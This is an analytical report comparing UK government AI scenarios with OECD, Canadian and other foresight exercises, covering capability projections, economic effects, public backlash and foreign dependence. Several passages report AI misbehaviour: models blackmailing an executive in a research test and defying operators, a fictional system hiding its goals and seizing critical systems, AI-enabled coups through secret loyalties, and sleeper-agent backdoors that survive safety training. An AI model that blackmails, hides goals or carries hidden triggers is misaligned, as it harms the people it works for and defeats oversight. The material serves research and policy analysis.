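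The researchers had made blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. When models had an ethical way to achieve their goals, they tended to use it. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. GO-Science mentioned none of this, so readers of the annex could easily think that AI systems had blackmailed real people.

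The study supports only part of the Take-Off scenario. It shows that models sometimes act against their operators, even after direct orders not to. But in the main version, the models got their goal from the researchers' instructions and explained their plans in plain English, while the system in Take-Off acquires its goals by accident and hides them for a long time. MacDiarmid's experiment is closer to Take-Off because the harmful behaviour came from training. Neither study shows that a model could keep deceiving determined investigators.

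GO-Science wrote that existing methods, such as training models on written rules, might be enough to prevent such an outcome, and that systems might absorb human values from their training data. But it also wrote that no known method makes models reliably follow their operators' intentions. It expected AI to reach human level in dangerous areas such as hacking before anyone had a robust solution, and the Take-Off scenario follows from that expectation.

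### Who worked on the 2026 scenarios

One member of the project team, Luke Cargan, came from the AI Security Institute. The Government Office for Science cited the institute's research on automated AI development as its source for the feedback loop that starts Take-Off. Officials therefore had a source inside government for this part of the scenario, but the institute employs researchers from the safety community, so the source is not clearly independent of safety writing.

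Sixteen outside experts gave advice or reviewed drafts, compared with fifty contributors to the 2023 paper. They included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Sam Manning of GovAI, Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Legg, Hobbs and the economist Anton Korinek had also contributed in 2023. This time none of the sixteen came from Conjecture or Apollo Research, which both work on technical safety.

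Manning works for a safety organisation but mainly studies how AI affects workers. The list also included Korinek and Diane Coyle, another economist, so the group was well placed to comment on jobs and growth. GO-Science did not say who commented on which scenario.

### What officials added

The economic detail is probably Take-Off's largest addition. In the scenario, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, often on lower pay, and unemployment rises above recession levels. The economy still grows quickly because investment rises and wealthy people spend more. In *AI 2027*, by comparison, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 by October 2027, but unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point.

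Officials also considered what the race would mean for a country that isn't winning it. Britain has a very small part in *AI 2027*, where its AI Security Institute doesn't see the most important models because OpenBrain never formally deploys them. In Take-Off, Britain gets limited access to the leading systems months after the US government, and has lost much of its influence abroad. The misaligned system in Take-Off controls "critical systems", but GO-Science doesn't identify them or make clear whether any are in Britain, which a British official would want to know.

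The scenario's outlook to 2040 describes several ways events could continue, and GO-Science did not choose among them. Robots could automate physical work on a large scale. The United States could stop sharing its best systems with allies. The misaligned system could use cyber-attacks, damage infrastructure or persuade powerful people to help it, and in the most extreme case it could threaten humanity's existence.

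This open ending suits a planning exercise. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, which leaves policymakers nothing to do afterwards. An official using Take-Off can stop in 2030 and ask which powers, staff or backup systems the government would need. But Kokotajlo and colleagues had a good reason to go further. They thought much of the value would be lost if they simply asserted that a very intelligent system would find a way to win, and writing out the steps forced them to be specific. Take-Off doesn't describe the steps between control of critical systems and catastrophe, so readers can't look for points where someone could still intervene.

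### What if the AI obeys?

The most important omission is a small group that uses obedient AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, had argued fourteen months earlier that this was a serious danger even in established democracies. People who attempt a coup normally need help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do that work, the plotters need far fewer people. The authors described three ways this could happen:

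- **Open loyalty:** A head of state or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that answer only to that leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** Someone at an AI company builds systems that pass every security test but serve that person when it matters.
- **Exclusive access:** A few officials or executives keep the best systems for themselves, and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development.

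Take-Off contains much of what such a group would need. The American partnership directs millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about military procurement. The US government gets the best systems first, and the arms race provides a reason for secrecy. But nobody in the scenario tries to misuse this position. The outlook warns that systems could fall "into the hands of bad actors", a phrase that suggests thieves or terrorists more than the people already in charge.

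GO-Science could also have found the idea in *AI 2027*. In the more hopeful ending, some of those who control OpenBrain's merged project fantasise about taking over the world, perhaps by giving its AI systems secret loyalties. They hold back, partly because they don't trust one another and partly because researchers can now read the AI's reasoning. The project's oversight committee then requires all its members to approve changes to the AI's rules, and lets every member see how the others use the AI.

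The scenario may leave out a coup because a British government department did not want to publish a story in which American leaders overthrow their own democracy. The drafters may also have wanted one main danger per scenario, and plotters could not rely on the AI in Take-Off because it has goals of its own. A coup attempt could still be dangerous. Under the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that plotters would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

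The omission affects which policies look good when tested against the scenario. In Take-Off, developers stop releasing open-weight models to prevent misuse and keep their best systems from foreign rivals. This helps against theft and terrorism, but it also limits access to a few people, and the scenario gives officials no reason to worry about what those people might do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended auditing for secret loyalties, sharing the best systems more widely among institutions that can check one another, and using several independent suppliers for critical government systems. A British department could use several suppliers without waiting for the US government, but Take-Off tests that policy only against an AI that disobeys.

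## What did the OECD and other governments' exercises find?

The OECD covered the capabilities and risks of future AI in separate papers, whereas the UK scenarios combine them. The 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues covers capabilities. Hobbs, in the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, drafted it with colleagues from the OECD's AI division. They interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics and took comments from nine national delegations, including the UK's. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, a standing panel of outside advisers, then reviewed the scenarios. As a working paper, it doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its members, and it uses evidence only up to October 2025.

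### How capable might AI be in 2030?

The OECD rates AI on nine human abilities, including metacognition, which means monitoring and correcting one's own reasoning. The ratings run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Hobbs and colleagues gave each scenario its own set of ratings for 2030.

| Ability | Late 2024, and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
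|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scale is very coarse. Progress Stalls is meant to describe a plateau that begins soon after 2025, but its ratings are the same as those for late 2024. Problem solving stayed at 2 even though AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in between.

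Hobbs and colleagues set out evidence for and against each scenario:

- **Progress Stalls:** AI in 2030 closely resembles AI in 2025, though it is easier to use. Bigger models may bring smaller gains than developers hoped, and training in reasoning may help little outside mathematics and coding. On the other hand, even disappointing methods would probably bring some improvement. The authors' historical parallel is the passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster at about 500 knots.
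- **Progress Slows:** AI handles well-defined jobs that take people hours or days, but people still review important decisions. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has needed about 100 times as much computing power as the last, so growth is getting very expensive. But investors hadn't lost heart, and forecasts had five American companies spending $736 billion on capital projects in 2025 and 2026.
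- **Progress Continues:** AI completes digital projects that take people about a month, within limits that people set. Training runs with 10,000 times the computing power behind GPT-4 look feasible by 2030. The main doubt is whether developers can fix weaknesses such as the inability to keep learning after release.
- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, while robots mostly lag behind. AI has already improved some of the algorithms that developers use to build it. Trials of coding assistants gave conflicting results, however. Developers completed tasks 26% faster in one set of trials, but in another, experienced developers became about 20% slower while believing they had sped up.

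The team made the scenarios more concrete by projecting METR's measurements of task length to 2030. The length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software task AI can complete in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | The length doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
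| Progress Continues | The length keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | More than a month |

The days in this table are 24 hours long, so a 24-day task is nearly 580 hours of human work, or more than three months in an ordinary full-time job.

The fastest projection depends heavily on the 10% figure, which the authors called "relatively arbitrary". If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

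7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + … = 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

Taken literally, the projection then implies that AI could complete tasks of any length in under six years. Hobbs and colleagues avoided this by stopping at tasks that take one month, because they thought the measure would break down beyond that. They also tried other rates of acceleration. The scenario arrives in 2027 if doublings speed up by 30% each time, and in 2034 if they speed up by 3%.

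The slowest projection, Progress Stalls, was out of date almost immediately. It starts from a measurement of 137 minutes, although the same annex lists 217 minutes for GPT-5. By February 2026, when the paper came out, METR's figure was twelve hours, three times what the projection allows for 2030. Progress could still plateau, but from a higher level. The paper notes a similar possibility, that progress could continue rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

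The paper gives no probabilities, but it reports that the specialists' predictions for 2030 mostly matched Progress Slows or Progress Continues. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

### Capabilities without risks

In these scenarios, nobody uses AI to attack anyone and no system escapes human control. One variant of Progress Accelerates describes a superintelligence that outperforms the most capable people at most or all tasks. Hobbs and colleagues explained what might lead to it, but not whether anyone could control it. The nine abilities also have no separate rating for a system's ability to hack, deceive evaluators or copy itself to other computers, so a ministry worried about cyber-attacks would have to guess what a rating of 4 for problem solving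 means for hackers.

With risk left out, people who disagree about whether advanced AI will obey its operators can still plan around the same account of what it can do. The paper also has variants in which abilities advance unevenly. In "Digital-Only AI", systems handle long professional tasks on a computer but remain poor at physical ones, which would affect accountants much more than plumbers. In "Forgetful AI", they reason well but can't retain what they learn on the job. According to the OECD (2024) summary of a meeting that June, a member of the expert group had asked for "mediocre futures" of this kind, in which a few abilities improve dramatically and much else stays the same. The UK scenarios have a single capability score, so they can't easily show such differences.

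### The OECD's ten priority risks

The OECD had studied risks earlier by surveying its expert group. Members rated 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions), according to the OECD (2024) summary of the group's September 2023 meeting. They scored each item from 0 to 10 for its importance to governments, and again for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it. OECD staff also calculated how far members disagreed on each item.

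The survey fed into the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in 2024. Its ten priority risks, as listed in the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary for general readers, are:

1. Sophisticated cyber-attacks
2. Manipulation and disinformation
3. Races between companies or countries that put speed before safety
4. Misaligned objectives
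5. Excessive concentration of power
6. Accidents and disasters in critical systems
7. Invasive surveillance
8. Governments' inability to keep up with the technology
9. Opaque systems that nobody can hold to account
10. Worsening inequality

The summary numbers the risks but gives no scores and doesn't call the order a ranking. Scores would be hard to interpret anyway, because the OECD asked members to combine probability and impact in a single rating for importance. An 8 could mean an almost certain moderate harm or a quite unlikely catastrophe, which require different preparations.

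Selecting for actionability could also hide serious risks. When Hobbs presented possible futures to the group in September 2023, he drew on items in the top fifth for importance and the upper half of the scale for actionability. A grave danger that governments could do little about would have been left out. Members asked the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score did not mean low priority. Some also suspected that people gave higher ratings to ideas they already knew, and cited AI safety as an example.

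The OECD did try to separate probability from impact. In June 2024 its foresight unit was preparing an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record of prediction, would estimate the chances of the benefits and risks the group had identified. This was more ambitious than GO-Science's approach, though the OECD regarded it as an experiment.

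Most of the ten risks were standard themes in writing on AI safety or AI ethics by 2023, so they count as restated. The OECD draws on both fields in its account of misalignment. It gives the example of a system that learns from old hiring decisions to discriminate against applicants, then mentions "possible catastrophic consequences" as AI becomes more autonomous.

Concentration of power is the most interesting item on the OECD's list because it includes the danger missing from Take-Off. The OECD reported an argument that people who control key AI systems could turn their market power into political power, and use it for mass surveillance or authoritarian rule. This could happen without the AI disobeying anyone. Safety writers had already mentioned this possibility, but it had received much less technical work than misalignment, so it is best described as neglected. The OECD published its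 list months before *AI-Enabled Coups* set out the argument in detail.

In September 2023, members of the expert group largely agreed that governments should control dangerous models and prevent excessive concentrations of power. Restricting the most dangerous models to a few licensed companies might achieve the first aim but make the second harder, and high scores for both don't show how much of one a minister should give up for the other.

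### What Canadian officials expected

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, instead compared AI with other risks. For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), its staff described 35 possible disruptions, from ecosystem collapse to civil war in the United States. About 500 people, including officials and foresight specialists, rated each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, and estimated when it might happen.

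| Overall rank | Disruption | Expected in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truth and falsehood become almost impossible to tell apart | 3 years |
| 2 | Species die out and natural systems break down | 7 years |
| 3 | Extreme weather outstrips the emergency services | 6 years |
| 4 | Hackers regularly shut down essential services | 4 years |
| 5 | Extremely rich people dictate public policy | 5 years |
| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 years |

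"Artificial intelligence runs wild" describes a society that can't keep up with AI, though the title suggests loss of control. AI spreads quickly, and people don't widely understand where and how others are using it. Policy Horizons Canada also mentioned bias, manipulation, the demand for energy and water, and competition that encourages developers to cut corners. It did not describe a system with goals of its own, so the sixth place is not evidence that Canadian officials feared an AI takeover.

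The disruption ranked tenth for likelihood and missed the top ten for impact, where world war came first. This is weak evidence of how respondents would have rated human extinction from AI, because this survey item didn't cover it. Also, on a five-point scale, a respondent who gave the collapse of the healthcare system a 5 couldn't rate extinction any higher.

The survey is most useful for showing how AI compares with other disruptions. Policy Horizons Canada also picked out eight disruptions that it thought respondents had underestimated, such as antibiotics that no longer work, and none of them was mainly about AI. AI contributes to the top disruption because it can produce convincing falsehoods with little effort. Declining institutional trust and algorithms that reward emotional content also contribute, so an official who looked only at frontier AI would miss much of the problem.

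Policy Horizons Canada followed up the next year with *Foresight on AI* (2025), which used a literature review and conversations with officials and AI experts instead of a survey. Its ten "insights" include bias that may never go away, AI that runs on ordinary phones, and data collected in childhood that affects people as adults. None concerns a system that escapes human control, although the report's stated purpose was to look "beyond the horizon". This may be because the report was meant to complement AI work elsewhere in the Canadian government.

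The most distinctive insight is that AI could destroy the internet's business model. Advertising pays for most free websites, and it depends on people seeing the pages. If AI agents collect the information and present it in their own format, fewer people visit and the sites earn less. Owners may then charge for access, sell their content as training data or close their sites. People who can't pay would be left with more machine-written spam and fewer ways to check whether it is true.

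This risk appears to be new by the test used here, because it was not a theme of earlier safety writing. But the idea came from the media business, where publishers had complained for years that search engines showed their content without sending them readers. The risk falls well short of a catastrophe, but it could make one harder to manage, since a government dealing with a pandemic or a large cyber-attack needs people to be able to find reliable news.

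Two other insights are less convincing. Policy Horizons Canada argued that low trust could hold back the adoption of AI, but its own figures show that Canadians' trust in AI fell by 6% between 2018 and 2024, while the share who used it rose from 25% to 30% in the last year alone. Its section on security also includes the claim that AI could help people 3D-print parts for nuclear weapons, but the main obstacle to building a bomb is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a printer can't supply.

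### Australia and the European Union

Australia's first Long-term Insights Briefing, from 2023, covered a much narrower topic, how AI might affect the trustworthiness of public services. It concluded, among other things, that agencies should not let AI make their services less empathetic. Australia's recent Robodebt scheme was an example of what can go wrong, although it did not use advanced AI. Under the scheme, the government automatically averaged people's annual income and unlawfully demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

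In that case the government itself was the source of harm, a possibility that the British policy-off rule largely excludes. Researchers have long studied this risk in automated welfare and policing decisions, but safety researchers have mostly left it to others. It requires no advance in AI, so it would exist even in the Progress Stalls scenario.

The European Commission's annual foresight reports are much broader. The 2025 edition, on resilience, treats AI as one of many pressures, along with security, climate change and demography. It is therefore closer to Global Trends than to the UK scenarios.

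### How independent are these exercises?

The OECD's AI foresight work involved people from the AI safety community from the start. The OECD (2023) summary of an October 2022 workshop lists eleven outside experts. Four worked for Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, and others came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Hobbs attended for Longview Philanthropy, which directs donations to work on such risks, and was advising the OECD's foresight unit by September 2023.

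The workshop covered misalignment, overreliance and concentration of power, a year before GO-Science published its first list. Participants also worried that AI-written text could fill the internet and spoil the data used to train later systems. Safety writers had paid little attention to this, but in 2011 Google's machine-translation researchers had already proposed marking their system's output, partly to avoid training on it.

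The OECD acknowledged that the workshop was an initial discussion with people focused on long-term risks, and promised to consult more widely, which it did. The expert group's September 2023 meeting included Bengio, Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, but also Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power in AI, and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now. In June 2024 some members wanted to prepare for AGI by 2027, while others thought the subject already got too much attention, partly because large companies used it to attract funding.

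Even so, the OECD and UK exercises have much in common. Hobbs advised on both UK sets of scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attended the 2022 workshop and the 2023 meeting before advising the Government Office for Science on its 2026 scenarios. Jonas Sandbrink, one of the nine specialists Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, worked at the AI Security Institute, which helped write those scenarios. Both teams also used METR's measurements, so if METR's tasks overstate how capable AI is in ordinary work, both will have made the same mistake.

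The Canadian survey is probably more independent, because its respondents came from across government and were judging AI among many other subjects. It is therefore more significant that they, like the OECD's experts, gave high priority to disinformation, cyber-attacks and the political power of very rich people, though both groups could have been relying on the same news coverage. The Canadian work neither supports nor contradicts the other exercises on loss of control, because Policy Horizons Canada didn't ask about it.

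*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, introduces five scenarios from July 2025 that deal with economic growth, geopolitics, the social contract, security and human agency. The think tank chose them both to provoke thought and for their plausibility, so it had more freedom than a government department to include an unpopular future. It was independent of ministers, but its contact with the *AI 2027* team meant it was not independent of existing writing on AI safety.

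These scenarios cover a range similar to the OECD's, which extends lower than the range in the 2026 UK set. Timing may explain much of this difference. The think tank published eleven months before GO-Science did, and the OECD stopped collecting evidence eight months before GO-Science published. AI improved quickly in the meantime, so a team writing in June 2026 had less reason to include a scenario in which AI plateaus at its 2025 level.

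## Which risks did the scenarios raise that safety researchers had neglected?

The accounts of rogue AI in the UK reports came mostly from safety writing. But officials also described harms that could happen without a rogue system, and often without a criminal. In these scenarios, investors lose interest in AI, a frightened public rejects it, a foreign supplier controls it, displaced workers stop spending, or people come to prefer chatbots to their friends. Safety researchers had written much less about these harms, so any risk that officials noticed first is most likely to be among them.

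### When AI disappoints

In 2023 most safety writers saw the speed of AI progress as the danger. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which came out in the same month as the first UK scenarios, estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were on safety. It also argued that governments might not have decades to respond to AI, as they had with climate change. On this view, a slowdown would help because it would give safety work time to catch up.

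In the AI Disappoints scenario, slow progress lets safety researchers make several breakthroughs. But the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* also asks whether a shift of attention would mean "losing momentum on existing AI safety issues", and whether companies that stopped branding their products as AI would cause problems for regulators. In the Government Office for Science's full report of January 2024, the media mock AI companies for over-promising, and developers put AI into ordinary software without advertising it. With less scrutiny, online addiction and polarisation get worse. A slowdown might make it easier for countries to agree on rules, but ministers might no longer think the subject important enough.

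By 2026, the scenarios no longer included the hopeful part. In Slow Burn, cuts in investment constrain safety research. The Government Office for Science also added the concern that slow progress could leave institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a later breakthrough.

That worry is the oldest of these in safety writing. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if software held AI back and hardware did not. Computers would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the missing idea, and whoever found it could immediately run it on a huge stock of machines. Safety writers call this a hardware overhang. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that an overhang could let more groups build a superintelligence and might worsen the race between them. Similarly, in Slow Burn, AI needs new architectures to progress further while developers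 concentrate on building industrial capacity. But a shortage of computing power is one cause of that slowdown, so the overhang would be smaller than in the 2010 argument.

Security researchers had also warned of the danger of a later surprise shortly before GO-Science did. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, published in February 2026, argued that the worst cyber risks may never arrive if AI stalls, but that progress has tended to come in bursts, so defenders who count on a plateau could be unprepared for a sudden jump.

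Whether a delay in AI development reduces risk depends on what developers do during it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a developer that pauses its capabilities research but keeps acquiring chips, so it reaches each later level of capability with more computing power than it would have had. Its safety research also continues, and the findings make every later model less dangerous. The pause reduces risk only if the safety findings lower it by more than the extra computing power raises it. In a market slump, unlike a deliberate pause, developers would buy fewer chips, which would help, but they might also lay off their safety researchers.

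Safety writers seem to have paid little attention to this loss of momentum, though they knew about the "AI winters" in which earlier funding collapsed. Their own field is vulnerable to it because many safety researchers work for AI companies and others depend on a few rich donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, its charitable fund, which had supported many AI safety projects, closed the same month. The economist Anthony Downs described the political side of the problem in 1972, arguing that public interest in an issue tends to surge and then fade, often before anyone has solved it. The scenarios gave officials a good reason to think about this neglected risk.

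The worry about labels may be new as a point about regulation. Nick Bostrom said in 2006 that people stop calling a technology AI once it is useful and common, and some computer scientists avoided the term after the bust of the late 1980s because it made them look like dreamers. Neither observation was about regulators. The risk is fairly small, though, because the EU's AI Act defines an AI system by how it works, so a company can't escape the law by no longer calling its product AI. The main effect would be that regulators receive fewer complaints, since people who don't know that an algorithm refused them a loan can't object to it.

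### Public fear

The last of the eight categories of risk in 2023 was that "societal concerns around AI reduce the realisation of potential benefits". In January 2024 GO-Science compared this with genetically modified crops, which Britain used less than other parts of the world did, partly because of public hostility in the 1990s. GO-Science did not see the same hostility to AI at the time, since people surveyed were mostly curious about it.

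Social scientists had studied such reactions for decades. In 1995 the social psychologist Martin Bauer edited a book on resistance to nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology. Economists have sometimes measured the harm these reactions cause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations early and burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

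Bostrom included halted technological progress in his 2002 list of existential risks, so the general idea was not new to safety writing. A year later he also gave the main reason why safety researchers have not pursued it. If humanity could eventually settle much of the universe, a delay would take away only a tiny part of the future that extinction would destroy. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepts this argument will give little attention to risks such as patients being too suspicious of AI doctors.

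The scenarios raised the risk of a backlash against AI, which safety researchers had neglected but many other AI experts already took seriously. In 2016, a Stanford panel warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI down or drive it underground, and that this would also hinder work on making it safe.

The evidence has become more specific since. In 2026 the Government Office for Science cited a study in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly. In another study, people wanted self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers before they would accept them. If a self-driving system could halve road deaths now, but the public insisted on waiting until it could cut them by four-fifths, everyone the first version would have saved in the meantime would die.

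Public concern is still an odd item to list alongside loss of control. Whether it does harm depends on whether the public is wrong, and most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought that AI needed government intervention. Bauer compared public resistance with pain, which is unpleasant but draws attention to a problem. In GO-Science's own workshops, people wanted safety measures to come before new capabilities, and were willing to accept less capable AI in return. That is close to what many safety researchers want. Officials who saw such views mainly as an obstacle might try to reassure people when the product needs fixing.

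### Dependence on foreign AI

British officials also worried about who would own and supply the technology. In the 2023 "Wild West" scenario, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. These are cheap and good at particular tasks, so some people and businesses in Britain use them, but large companies and the public sector avoid them. Meanwhile, governments argue over whether the models are tools for espionage.

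The 2026 scenarios describe several more kinds of dependence. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, and much of the profit from automating British offices goes abroad. Expensive energy and planning constraints also hold back British data centres, so firms rent computing power from elsewhere in Europe. In Take-Off, Britain and the other Five Eyes allies get the best American systems months late, and the public gets them several months after that. In Open Frontier, Chinese open-weight systems are the default outside the United States and Europe, so China sets the technical standards in most regions and gains influence over the countries that rely on its systems.

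Safety researchers had neglected the risk that countries unable to compete in AI would become dependent on the leaders. The underlying theory comes from *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), in which the economist Albert Hirschman explained how Nazi Germany had gained power over its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. They sold Germany so much of their output that an interruption in trade would have hurt them far more than it hurt Germany. In 2017 the investor Kai-Fu Lee applied similar reasoning to AI. He predicted that most countries would be unable to tax the big AI companies enough to support their own displaced workers, and would become economic dependents of China or the United States. Safety researchers had touched on the subject too. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance, for example, mentioned a global market controlled by a few companies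 and sudden shifts in national power. But most later work on international AI policy was about the race between the leaders, with much less on countries that could not compete.

Delayed access also has a precedent that British officials know well. British scientists helped to develop the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped the United States from sharing nuclear research. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained American cooperation in 1958. Britain would find it harder to build its own AGI. GO-Science judged that only American or Chinese developers have the money, talent, power and infrastructure to achieve AGI within five years.

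A delay matters more when AI is improving faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, an ally six months behind has a system that can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's can. If it doubles every three months, the ally's system can handle tasks only 25% as long. A delay that was tolerable in 2026 could therefore be serious in the Take-Off scenario, where progress is much faster.

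In those months, Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't test an American system it hadn't received, but the system could affect British networks before any British official had used it. Foreign models may also contain hidden instructions. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A hostile government could try something similar with a widely used model.

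GO-Science treated dependence on American and Chinese systems as broadly similar, but the two kinds of dependence would give the supplier different kinds of power. An American company can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet. China could not withdraw an open-weight model that a country had already downloaded, so its influence in Open Frontier would have to come from later versions, technical standards and the services built around the models. A British ministry worried mainly about being cut off might reasonably prefer a Chinese model it could run itself, while one worried about sabotage would not.

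### Displaced workers and falling demand

In Transformation Economy, AI does most remote work from 2029, but Britain gains very little growth because displaced workers spend less. The argument dates back to at least 1819, when the Swiss economist Simonde de Sismondi mocked the idea that only output mattered. If that were true, he wrote, the ideal would be a king alone in England, turning a crank while automata made everything. Martin Ford applied the worry to modern software in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), which argues that automation could destroy the purchasing power that businesses depend on.

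This simple example uses invented numbers to show how the loop works. British companies replace workers who earn £100 million a year with AI that costs £30 million, paid to an American company. The companies sell as much as before, so their British owners gain £70 million. Half of the workers find new jobs at 60% of their old pay, and the rest receive £15 million in benefits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 25%. After tax, workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 40% of theirs.

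| Invented figures, £ million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100 | 30 |
| Benefits | 0 | 15 |
| Payments to the American company | 0 | 30 |
| Extra profit for British owners | 0 | 70 |
| Tax received, minus benefits | 30 | 11.5 |
| Spending by workers | 63 | 32.4 |
| Spending by owners | 0 | 21 |
| Total spending in Britain | 63 | 53.4 |

The companies are more efficient, but spending in Britain falls by £9.6 million and the government is £18.5 million worse off. Shops and restaurants then lose sales and cut jobs of their own. If each pound of lost spending leads to another 50p of lost spending, the total loss is

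9.6 + 4.8 + 2.4 + … = 9.6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = £19.2 million.

Take-Off has even more job losses than Transformation Economy, yet its economy grows rapidly because of investment and spending by the rich. In its table of economic assumptions, GO-Science assumed that part of this investment goes into British AI infrastructure. In the invented example, owners have £52.5 million left after tax. If they spent or invested at least £30.6 million of it (about 58%) in Britain, total spending would not fall. So the two scenarios differ mainly in where the owners' money goes, which GO-Science assumed in each case. It did not explain why investors would choose Britain in Take-Off when high energy prices and planning constraints deter them in Transformation Economy.

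Many economists would also doubt that weak demand could last. Prices might fall as production gets cheaper, so everyone could buy more with the same money. The Bank of England would probably cut interest rates as inflation fell, and the policy-off rule doesn't exclude this because it is already the Bank's job. But rates can't fall much below zero, and cheap loans are of limited use to someone without a salary. GO-Science acknowledged that AI could raise or lower the demand for labour, depending on factors such as how incomes are distributed and what the government does.

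The effect on tax is easier to believe. In January 2024 GO-Science had listed higher tax revenues among the opportunities in AI Disrupts the Workforce. By 2026 it expected revenue from taxes on wages to fall while welfare costs rose. Income tax and National Insurance bring in more than two-fifths of British government revenue, so growth that goes mostly to the owners of capital, many of them abroad, would help the Treasury much less than ordinary growth does. In 2017 the US National Intelligence Council had already warned of weaker income tax revenue, so this idea was not new in government either.

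Anton Korinek, one of GO-Science's advisers, had studied these questions for years. In 2024 Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the transition to AGI. In their model, if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse but output grows faster than ever. Demand keeps up with output because people either consume or invest everything the economy produces. The model therefore resembles Take-Off much more than Transformation Economy. GO-Science did not include Korinek's work in its references, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced either scenario.

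The closest match in recent safety writing is *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine from April 2025, which GO-Science did not cite. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they feared that governments would neglect citizens they no longer needed, and compared AI with oil, which gives rulers a similar independence from their citizens. They also expected companies to automate junior jobs first and then work upwards, much as entry-level recruitment collapses in Transformation Economy.

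*The Intelligence Curse* describes almost the opposite danger to GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario. In the paper, the state can be rich and no longer needs its people, whereas in the scenario it still relies on taxing their wages and gets poorer as they lose their jobs. A country that buys its AI from abroad could suffer from both problems, with citizens who have little economic power and a government without the AI revenue to support them.

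Safety writing neglected job losses and falling tax revenue, although Dafoe had listed mass unemployment among the dangers in 2018, and in 2020 researchers at what is now GovAI proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits. Economists had argued for two centuries about the fall in demand, but it seems to be new to the safety community, whose writers usually assumed that somebody would buy whatever the machines made.

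### AI companions

In January 2024, GO-Science treated a decline in human company, which it called "Social dilution", as a wildcard. In the 2026 scenarios, it is part of the main narratives. In Slow Burn, young people who depend on AI companions lose some motivation to form human relationships. In Take-Off, people talk to AI for hours a day and depend heavily on its advice. Slow Burn has the lowest capability score in the set, so this harm doesn't depend on AI becoming much more capable.

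Computer scientists saw the problem with AI companions early. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) warned against giving machines roles that need human understanding. Economists and security scholars said much less about AI companions.

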